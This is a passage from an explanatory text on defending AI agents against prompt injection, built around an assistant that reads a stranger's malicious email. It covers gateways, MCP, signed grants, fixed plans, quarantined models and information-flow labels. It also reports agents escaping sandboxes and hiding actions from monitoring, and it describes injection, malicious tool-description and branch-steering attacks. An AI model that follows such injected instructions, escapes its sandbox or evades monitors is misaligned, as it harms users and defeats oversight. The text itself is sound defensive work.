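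The model can continue to produce output for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the system stores recent answers about which jobs may continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other processes may keep running, although they can get no more output from the model. A command the model has already issued could therefore still have effects. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop. Control Room addresses the failed stop in September, but a person who takes two hours to decide would still delay the stop by two hours.

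Most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent measurements of Control Room's performance. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

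### Whether sandboxing is enough for very capable agents

These incidents started a dispute about how far developers can rely on sandboxes. Green (2026), a cryptographer, tries to weigh other people's arguments on the question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* In his account of the July incident, OpenAI neglected routine security work when it rebuilt the compromised package service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

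Such lapses support the view that sandboxing can work if companies do it properly. The agents in July got out through a service OpenAI had chosen to make available, and the September agent used a configuration error. Developers can remove unnecessary services and test configurations. Anthropic also found that its standard isolation software held up while its own proxy failed. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who argued that sandboxing these models is harder than the public assumes but still tractable.

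OpenAI's later tests weaken this argument. Its agents escaped from virtual machines, so the problem was not limited to the openings. They also found previously unknown software flaws, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. A sandbox's guarantee depends on correct isolation software. If an agent can find new flaws in that software faster than its developers can, a good record against earlier attackers is weaker evidence of how long the boundary will hold.

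Other safeguards can reduce the number of attempts, but a sandbox still has to stop the rest. In tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxing with alignment training, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

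People also disagree about how much isolation is worth the drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically disconnecting data centres would require research teams to work at sites around the world, and questioned whether the added security would justify this. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that complex web research is difficult to simulate faithfully offline. If that is right, models trained entirely on stored pages may learn less about the sites they will later use.

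The evidence from 2026 is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone for models that can discover new software flaws. It is less informative about ordinary products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, and the July tests deliberately encouraged attacks on software. But a product often needs connections that a training run does not. Priya's assistant has to reach a live mail server to write to Daniel, and the network rule that allows this connection does not determine which messages the assistant may send.

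## Checking each tool call before it runs

A network rule can let the assistant reach the bank, but deciding which bills it may pay requires a check on each tool call. Suppose Priya asks it to pay her stationery supplier, Marlow Paper, up to 200 pounds before Friday. Her mailbox contains Marlow's invoice for 45 pounds and the stranger's invoice.

### One call through a gateway

1. The model proposes a call to `pay_invoice`, with a supplier and an amount.
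2. The gateway parses the call. It checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types, and it refuses anything it cannot read unambiguously.
3. The gateway applies its policy to the tool, the arguments and the session, meaning what the agent has already read and done.
4. If the policy permits the call, the gateway issues a grant, a record that allows this call, or a few like it, for a short time.
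5. Just before execution, the gateway compares the call with the grant again. In the meantime, the call may have changed, or the grant may have expired or been used up.
6. The tool runs, and its result returns to the model. If the gateway refuses the call, it can return the reason, so that the model can try something else.

A simple gateway can combine steps 3 to 5 into one check. Separate grants are useful when permission must outlast a single call or pass to another agent.

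Parsing alone provides little security, because the stranger's invoice has a valid supplier and a valid amount. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a gateway that checked only the format of each call. In all 192 test cases, text from an untrusted source determined an argument it had no authority to set, and the call ran.

### The Model Context Protocol

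Gateways usually sit on the connection between an agent and its tools. Many agents make this connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Without a common protocol, a developer would have to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages. With `tools/list`, the agent's program asks a server which tools it offers, and the server replies with their names, descriptions and argument formats. With `tools/call`, the program runs one of them:

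```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "Marlow Paper", "amount": 45}}}
```

An MCP gateway receives these messages in place of the servers and passes on the calls it permits. Some gateways show the model every tool, while others shorten the list by letting the model search for what it needs. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven widely used gateways on 524 tasks, adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. With GPT-5.1, agents completed more ordinary tasks when they saw every tool. With GPT-5.4, that gap closed, but indirect attacks still succeeded substantially less often with the search gateways. Almost all of the remaining difference came from attacks that plant a malicious tool, presumably because a model that searches sees fewer planted tools.

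The protocol does not enforce any of this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, points out that authorisation is optional in MCP and that many implementations have none. A gateway also cannot control tools that an agent reaches without going through it, such as those built into the agent.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A gateway whose rules depend on earlier calls must therefore keep its own record of them. A server that needs to connect several calls, for example to fill a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model repeats in later calls. According to the specification, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability". The server must therefore check the caller's rights on every call, or it becomes a confused deputy for anyone who learns the identifier.

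### AgentCap: a signed grant for each permission

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, *AGENTCAP*, November 2026) divides the work of checking each tool call among three components. A wrapper around the agent's tools submits each call that the model proposes. A policy engine decides whether to permit the call and, if so, signs a token. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the MCP server. A manipulated model can propose any call, but it cannot sign a token, and the gateway does not forward calls without one.

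Before issuing a token, the policy engine checks seven conditions:

- For the agent, it checks that AgentCap has not cut it off for earlier misbehaviour and that its trust score is high enough.
- For the request, it checks that the tool is in the catalogue, that the declared purpose is on the tool's list, and that protected arguments have acceptable sources.
- For the session, it checks that the agent already holds any grants this one requires, such as permission to read the account balance, and that the new grant would not complete a forbidden combination.

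The check on sources stops the stranger. AgentCap records where each value appeared, using labels that the policy's author assigns to tools and fields. Priya's own request names Marlow Paper, so the assistant may pay Marlow even though the name also appears in an email. The stranger's account appears only in an email, so the policy engine refuses to issue a token. The declared purpose is much weaker evidence, because the model supplies it. Checking it only prevents a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

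The token lists the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with its expiry time and the number of calls it allows. It is signed, so the gateway can detect any alteration. The gateway separately checks facts that can change, such as whether the token has calls left. A token is text, so it can leak, but the gateway rejects a copy if it recognises that a different agent is using it.

An agent can also delegate part of its authority to another. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the number of calls, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed. A child's grant, marked with a prime, is valid only if

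*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

The child can perform the same action on the same resource as its parent, with the same or tighter limits on calls and time. Each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed, so the chain must end. To verify a call by the child, the gateway checks every signature back to the policy engine's original token and confirms that nobody has revoked any grant in the chain.

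### A worked example: 200 pounds before Friday

AgentCap's budget counts calls, and its published policy language has no field for an amount of money. For Priya's payment, a developer would have to add limits on the supplier and the amount. Suppose that on Tuesday the assistant receives such a grant and delegates part of it to a helper agent that processes invoices:

| Limit | Assistant | Helper |
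|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Payments from Priya's account | Payments from Priya's account |
| Supplier (added) | Marlow Paper | Marlow Paper |
| Total amount (added) | £200 | £50 |
| Calls | 5 | 2 |
| Expires | End of Thursday | Wednesday noon |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

The gateway then receives these requests:

| Request | Decision | Helper has left | Left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
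| Tuesday: helper pays Marlow £45 | Allowed | £5 | £155 |
| Tuesday: helper pays Marlow £10 | Refused: over the helper's limit | £5 | £155 |
| Tuesday: helper pays the stranger £5 | Refused: wrong supplier | £5 | £155 |
| Thursday: assistant pays Marlow £160 | Refused: over the total | Expired | £155 |
| Thursday: assistant pays Marlow £120 | Allowed | Expired | £35 |
| Friday: assistant pays Marlow £30 | Refused: expired | Expired | Expired |

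Comparing each child with its parent would not be enough to protect the 200 pounds. If the assistant gave 50 pounds to each of five helpers, every grant would be smaller than the assistant's, but together the helpers could spend 250. The gateway has to deduct each payment from the helper's allowance and from every allowance above it:

```
def verify_and_spend(grant, call, now):      # runs as one indivisible step
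    chain = [grant] + parents(grant)
    ok = (call.tool == "pay_invoice"
          and call.supplier == grant.supplier
          and all(valid(g) and now < g.expires
                  and g.calls_left >= 1
                  and call.amount <= g.money_left for g in chain))
    if ok:
        for g in chain:
            g.calls_left -= 1
            g.money_left -= call.amount
    return ok
```

The check and the deduction have to happen in one step. Otherwise two helpers could each ask for the last 35 pounds at the same moment, and both requests would pass.

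The example leaves out AgentCap's trust score. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal or other anomaly multiplies its score by 0.7. After two anomalies the agent loses the authority to change anything, and after three AgentCap cuts it off. This limits an agent's ability to exploit gaps in the policy by probing for them. But the sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a new payment grant. A single refusal reduces the score to 0.56, and each normal call closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so the agent needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. A stranger whose email provokes one refused call could therefore delay Priya's payments. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial still went through, so a developer can presumably find gentler settings.

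Restricting a sub-agent's permissions also does not make its answers reliable. Anthropic warns that a developer may trust text from a company's own sub-agent more than a raw tool result. If the sub-agent has read the stranger's email, the injected instruction can then reach the main agent with more credibility than it had in the email.

### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 attacked tasks in one version of AgentDojo and on the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, another public benchmark.

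| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |

A third of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, while the models Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all of them. This may be because GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, then froze them before the tests. Developers of a real product would know the tools but not every task in advance.

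A smaller test shows why expiry times and call limits are not enough. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in the scenario and completed the intended work, while a version with only time and call limits let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which adds almost no delay.

### Tying each argument to its source

AgentCap relies on a policy that someone writes in advance. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) presents IntentCap, which has a language model draft a short-lived grant for the current task. A deterministic checker, an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same input, decides whether the grant is valid.

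The checker divides the agent's input into four sources and lets each fill only certain fields of the grant. The user's request supplies the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool definitions supply the format of the call, and the environment, including files and tool results, supplies observed values.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report them as an issue in a named code repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to use the attacker's repository instead. These may fool the model into drafting a grant for that repository. The checker looks for the repository's name in the user's request, does not find it, and refuses. A list of banned sites would probably have missed the attack, because the attacker's repository is on the same legitimate site as the user's. The same check would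 also catch an accidental error, such as the model misreading a table heading as a repository name.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap's checker accepted none that it should have refused. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events. This supports keeping the sources separate, but replaying recorded events is an easier test than a live attack. They have not measured how often attacks succeed against a running agent, how much delay the checks add, or how well the system resists attackers who adapt to it. IntentCap also depends on classifying text correctly. It treats messages from the user as the user's intent, so a prompt pasted by a deceived employee is a difficult case. The prototype denies authority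 to pasted documents whose source is unclear.

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity, from July 2026, applies a similar idea at the moment of execution. Suppose an agent reads a log of failed tests and repairs the code. The log may tell it which file failed, but should not be able to choose another tool, declare the change approved or trigger a second attempt. The gate records the exact action in a manifest and requires three kinds of authority for it:

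- Every protected argument must have a source that may set it. Trusted code can check a file path from the log and release it for the path argument, but for no other.
- If the tool will interpret an argument, trusted code must approve the resulting effect. For a software patch, that is the exact change to the repository, not the text of the patch.
- The agent must hold an unused permission to make this call now.

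All three approvals refer to the same manifest, so any later change to the action invalidates them. The third requirement prevents an agent from reusing an approval to pay the same invoice twice.

In the main test, the agents safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks. In 73 other cases the gate could not parse the model's output, in 61 nobody had authorised the effect, and in 35 the action ran but did not solve the task. Another 720 runs on AgentDojo produced 199 safe completions, but these runs combine six experimental conditions, so they do not give a success rate for the complete system. No unauthorised action got through the protected gate in either test.

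That result depends on the policies, which define what counts as unauthorised, so it shows that the gate enforced its rules but not that the rules were good. A test of 20 attacks gives some idea of what the extra requirements contribute. A simplified check on the source of each argument stopped 12, and the full gate stopped all 20. Some of the attacks the simpler check missed used acceptable arguments in a call that nobody had authorised.

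### Who writes the policy

In all of these systems, the policy is part of the trusted computing base, and somebody has to write it.

A developer knows the tools but has to classify many details. Santos-Grueiro's policies cover 24 kinds of action with 149 arguments. A first audit found 18 problems, including rules that accepted approval in ordinary prose. AgentCap comes with a program that searches a policy for contradictions. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because the permission to do so required a second permission that the policy forbade an agent to hold at the same time. Mistakes like that show up as soon as someone needs the function, but an overly permissive rule may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it.

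An administrator can set limits for a whole organisation, and a gateway is a convenient place to enforce them. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that handles access control centrally, so that each tool's developer has less to build. But the administrator doesn't know what each employee is asking an agent to do. A rule that lets the accounts department pay suppliers would also let an agent following an injected instruction pay the wrong supplier.

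Users often approve more access than a task needs. The NSA describes an MCP server for GitHub, a site that stores software projects. Users gave the server blanket access to their accounts, which allowed malicious tools to read private projects and copy their contents into public ones.

A model can write a policy for each task, but may get it wrong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, in which the agent's own model generates the rules while the agent runs. Agents using GPT-4o completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78.35% under AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls because they permitted only the arguments the model had predicted. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), people write the policy, and a model judges whether the agent has met its conditions. The surrounding program blocks every call that would change anything until the model judges that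 the conditions are met. The block itself is reliable, but the program lifts it even if that judgement is wrong. IntentCap avoids this by letting the model draft a grant but not approve it.

Each source of rules has a different weakness, so some systems combine several. *Agentao* (2026) applies the user's rules along with fixed safety checks and limits for the current task, which a broad permission from the user cannot override. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) allows a call only if both the user's side and the tool's provider permit it, and refuses the call if their policies conflict.

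### Asking a person

A gateway can also pause a call and ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the program show the arguments before sending them.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic added Claude Code's sandbox because it was concerned about approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking individual steps and started watching for signs that the agent was going wrong. To do this, users must be able to follow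 the work, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands or several agents run at once.

One remedy is to ask the user less often. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that approves commands that seem safe. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

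Approval prompts are most useful when they are rare and specific. If the gateway allows routine payments to Marlow automatically and prompts Priya only about a new supplier, she has a reason to read the prompt. It should show her the account and the amount, because approving the payment tool in general would not show that she had approved this particular bill.

### What a correct gateway still lets through

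A permitted call can carry harmful content, such as a distorted summary for Daniel. Some successful attacks on AgentCap were of this kind, because the attacker only wanted the agent to give a misleading answer. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label as untrusted. In a separate review, 11 of 40 tasks that had passed Santos-Grueiro's gate still needed a person to check the work, for example because the agent had not written tests.

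Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what else the session includes. The danger arises when the same session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. A gateway can forbid that combination, as AgentCap does, but only if its author has identified which tools provide each part.

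A tool may do more than its description says. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but the mark does not stop the server from deleting files when an agent calls that tool. The specification therefore tells clients not to trust such marks unless they trust the server. The gateway can inspect the call and the result, but not what the server does in between.

A tool's description can itself be an attack, since the model reads it. In a demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server showed a harmless tool description at installation and changed it after its second use. The new description led the agent to disclose the user's messages.

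A gateway can detect that change by comparing each description with an approved copy, but it cannot detect a change in the code behind an unchanged description. *ACLE-MCP* ties each grant to a recent check of the software the provider is running, so the provider cannot substitute another program after approval. It does not try to prevent prompt injection, and the approved program may still have flaws.

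Checking each call is least useful for a general tool such as a shell, which runs any command the model writes. The effect of `python chart.py`, for example, depends on the contents of that file, which the agent may have just written through another permitted call. Santos-Grueiro's design has trusted code build each command from a short list of approved purposes, and it never runs shell text from an untrusted source. The approval also covers the folder, network access and files that the command may use. In practice, this replaces the shell with a set of narrow tools. If a developer keeps a real shell, the gateway can control whether a command starts, but only a sandbox can limit what it does after that.

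## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

A gateway checks tool calls that the model proposes after reading the stranger's email. A developer can instead have the planner, the part of an agent that chooses tool calls, decide on every call before the agent reads any email. The planner works from Priya's request alone. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, so the stranger's text can't add a payment to it.

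*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this property control-flow integrity, a term from software security. It means that data can change the values a program works with, but not which operations it performs or their order. The plan describes actions, like the values that the pure function `assistant` returned, except that the planner writes all of it in advance.

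The guarantee holds only if the planner's inputs, the user's request and the tool descriptions, contain no text from an attacker. A malicious tool description, like the one that exposed a user's WhatsApp messages, would reach the planner before it wrote the plan. The program that executes the plan must also reject any call that is not in the plan. In some agents a second model carries out each step, and Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving that model only the tool for the current step, so that it cannot send an email during a calculation.

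*PlanGuard* (2026) uses the same idea to check an ordinary agent. An isolated planner, which sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, lists the actions the task needs. The agent then works as usual, while PlanGuard compares each action the agent attempts with the list and allows exact matches. Other actions go to a second stage, because two models may write the same date differently, such as `last_week` and `lastweek`.

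### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs that give up some generality. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

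| Pattern | What the model sees | What it may output | What an injection can still change | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no tool results | A choice from a fixed list of actions | From the data, nothing; from the request, which listed action runs | Requests the developer did not foresee, and answers that require the model to read data |
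| Plan then execute | The request while planning, tool results afterwards | A list of calls, then text for any gaps in them | The text in the gaps | Choosing the next call from an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | One document for each copy of the model | A restricted answer, such as yes, no or a number | The answer about that document | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
| Dual model | Planner: the request and the names of results; quarantined model: the untrusted data | Planner: tool calls; quarantined model: an answer | The content behind the names | Choosing the next call from content the planner cannot see |
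| Code then execute | The request and the tool descriptions | A program, which may call quarantined models | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs | Steps that the planner could not list in advance |
| Context minimisation | First the request, then only the results of a query | A query, then a reply | The query, if the injection is in the request | Replies that use details the query left out |

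A customer service chatbot can work as an action selector. It translates each message into one of a few actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or opening the page for changing a password. For Priya's request, the developer would have had to foresee the need for an action that summarises emails for Daniel, and something other than the selector would have to write the summary.

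Map-reduce suits searches. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice, and the file cannot affect the answer about any other file.

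Context minimisation mainly defends against injections in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to grant a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query. The program then removes the message from the context, so the model that writes the reply receives the current offers but not the instructions about the discount.

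### Priya's request under a fixed plan

Under plan then execute, the planner turns the request to summarise three emails for Daniel into two calls:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
send_email(to="Daniel", body=____)
```

The program runs the first call and gives the emails to the model, which may now only fill the gap. The stranger's passage contains instructions to forward the emails and pay the invoice, but the program does neither because those actions are not in the plan. Daniel's address is part of the plan, so the model cannot change it.

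But the model writes the body after reading all three emails, so the stranger may be able to control every word. Daniel could receive a summary that leaves out the other two emails, or a false message in Priya's name asking him to pay the invoice himself.

The protection depends on how much of each call the plan fixes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits only to the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A plan that also fixed the folders would prevent this. Some requests necessarily leave more of the call open. If Priya asks her assistant to reply with whatever information a sender wants, an injection in the sender's email could make it look up extra information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters.

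### A quarantined model writes the summary

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in a blog post in 2023. The planner never reads the emails, even after it has written the plan. It passes them to a quarantined model, a language model that reads untrusted data but has no tools and returns only an answer. Priya's request now takes three calls:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
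send_email(to="Daniel", body=summary)
```

1. The program reads the emails and stores them under the name `emails`. The planner learns only the name.
2. The quarantined model receives the text and writes a summary, which the program stores as `summary`.
3. The planner asks to send `summary` to Daniel. The program replaces the name with the text just before it runs the call.

The planner sees only names, so nothing the stranger wrote can influence which calls it chooses. It can therefore choose each call after the previous one has run, instead of writing the whole plan in advance.

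The stranger therefore cannot change the recipient, but can still falsify the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They point out that a stricter policy could require every argument to come from a trusted source. But the assistant could not then send Daniel any summary of a stranger's email.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses a formal model that assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer and can base it on everything the quarantined model received, including secrets. A developer should therefore give the quarantined model only what the question requires. If its input also included Priya's calendar, the summary could disclose her appointments to Daniel. The summary could also contain a new injection aimed at Daniel's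 assistant.

Combining the dual-model pattern with map-reduce limits the damage. The program can call the quarantined model once for each email and join the three summaries itself. The stranger then controls only the summary of his own email.

With code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program with loops and conditions. Dongol describes CaMeL, a system of this kind, as keeping untrusted content away from the component that plans tool calls.

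### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues define which tasks a fixed sequence of calls can complete. A task *t* consists of a request, a list of tools and a set *D* of datastores that the agent might encounter, such as all possible contents of Priya's mailbox and calendar. For each datastore *d*, the set ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) contains every sequence of actions that would complete the task. Queries to the model do not count as actions here. The task is data-independent if

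⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence of tool calls, with its final reply, works for every datastore. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

The summary for Daniel is data-independent. Its text varies with the emails, but the calls refer to it by name and stay the same.

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to check her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A correct sequence of calls must create the event if an email requests a meeting and must not create it otherwise, so any fixed list of calls is wrong in one of the two cases.

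Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an agent does when it obeys a prompt injection, except that in that case the user did not ask for it.

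### A yes or no in place of the text

A partial remedy is to let a very small part of the data influence the plan. For the meeting request, the program could look like this:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
answer = quarantined("Does any email request a meeting?",
                     emails, output=yes_or_no)
if answer == "yes":
    event = quarantined("Extract the date, time and guests",
                        emails, output=event_details)
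    create_event(event)
```

The software that runs the quarantined model restricts the model's first answer to "yes" or "no", so the stranger cannot pass an instruction through it. In Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, the planner reads this answer and then chooses the remaining calls. In the program above, the planner wrote both outcomes in advance. Either way, the stranger can flip the answer, which gives him one bit of influence over the sequence of actions. He can also influence the date and the guest list, because they come from the emails.

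A choice from a short list works the same way. The quarantined model might choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, or about 1.6 bits for these three.

However, the number of bits is a poor measure of the possible harm. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, one bit is enough to lose the money. Ten yes-or-no answers together can select among 1,024 paths. The developer therefore has to make sure every path is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it.

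Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, use a different standard for which tasks are possible. They rule out a task only if its operations have to come from untrusted content. The meeting request is possible by this standard because a program can contain both outcomes. Finding an email from Priya's boss and doing whatever it says is impossible because the operations would have to come from the email.

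Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. The analysis found no impossible tasks of this kind, and in 81% of the tasks the program did not need a language model while it ran. But the analysis assumed that every site offers a complete set of trusted functions, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are often less clearly defined than benchmark tasks.

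### Websites and desktops

Chow and colleagues tested a fixed plan for using websites, although a web agent normally looks at each page before it decides what to do next. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program before it contacts the site, tests the program against simulated responses and then runs it on the live site. Most sites lack suitable documented functions, so the team first built a set by hand for each of four sites.

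Across three language models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that had the same functions and could also use a browser. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya's advantage was only 2.4 percentage points and came entirely from a discussion forum. On the other three sites, it matched the ordinary agent on one and did worse on two. It also cost about twice as much per task and took 327 seconds instead of 87, not counting the work of building the functions.

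None of the 84 attacks in the security test led Baya to take a step towards the attacker's goal, with any of the three models used. On average, 16.2% of attacks influenced an intermediate step taken by the ordinary agent with the same functions. Even against the ordinary agents, at most 5.6% of attacks in any setting achieved their final goal, so the practical difference in this test was smaller than the gap between 0% and 16.2%.

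Baya is resistant partly because it rarely needs a quarantined model. Only 11 of 627 programs sent website content to a language model. The rest processed it with ordinary code, which cannot follow an instruction in a product review.

An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans as structured lists of calls with limited support for loops and conditions. Switching to Python raised its average success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 66.9% to 82.4%.

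*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, an agent that operates a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. The plan is fixed before any screenshot is read, so it needs branches for possibilities such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that covers the page. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second query compares the description with the states listed in the plan, and the program follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that did not run.

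Foerster and colleagues report that this design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without the isolation, and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt solved 28.4%. Making five attempts at a payment or a message is unrealistic unless something can undo the failures. Results depended mainly on the planner, and the planners tested were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

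A variant that called the planner again at every step, while still hiding the screen from it, solved about as many of 60 tasks within five attempts as planning once did. It used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an agent without the isolation, compared with 1.88 times as many for planning once.

A plan fixes less of what an assistant does on a desktop than it does for Priya's assistant. The call `send_email(to="Daniel")` names its recipient, but the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at that position, and the quarantined model supplies the position. An attacker who deceives this model can steer the program into a harmful branch that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this attack "branch steering". They tested two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and the other used other models to check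 the answer. They found attacks that got past each.

Programming agents fit this approach worst. An agent that repairs code usually has to read a failed test before it knows which file to change. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose lets the agent see outside code and documentation only as a formal list of functions. A quarantined model prepares the list under strict rules, such as a 30-character limit on each name. The agent loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. A database agent has a similar problem, because it can write a query in advance but cannot read the results and decide it needs another.

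### When the plan fails

A sensible plan can still fail, for example because a site requires a field that its documentation describes as optional. Designers disagree about whether to report such failures to the planner. In *SPA* (2026), the planner runs once for each request and receives neither results nor error messages, because repeated planning could expose it to an attacker's text.

Chow and colleagues found that web agents need to repair their plans. Baya's planner can revise a program up to three times, but it receives only error messages that the trusted functions generate. A message can indicate that the quantity is missing, but it must not include a product description or a username, since a stranger could have written either. The trusted computing base therefore includes the error handling of every function.

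Repairs cannot help if a task needs a step that the user's request did not determine. Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent should then stop, explain the problem and ask the user for a new request. But as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, fixing the plan first does not protect against injections in the user's own prompt. If Priya pastes the stranger's email into her new request, the planner reads the email before writing the plan.

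## Labels that follow data to the tool call

A fixed plan stops the stranger's email from adding a tool call, but it also rules out tasks in which the assistant must read something before choosing the next step. Information-flow control lets the assistant choose as it goes and keeps a record of what may have influenced each choice. Every piece of data receives a label when it enters the system, and anything computed from that data receives a label at least as strict. Before a tool call runs, the surrounding program checks the call's labels against a policy. Denning published the label model that most such systems use in 1976, long before language models.

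### How labels combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), and either trusted (T) or untrusted (U).

The symbol ⊑ means "at most as restrictive as", so L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U. A summary of several emails is therefore secret if any of them is secret, and untrusted if any of them is untrusted. Mathematicians call a set of labels with such an order a lattice, though a full lattice also has an operation opposite to the join, which the system described below does not need. The two kinds of label form pairs, from (T, L) for trusted public data to (U, H) for untrusted secret data.

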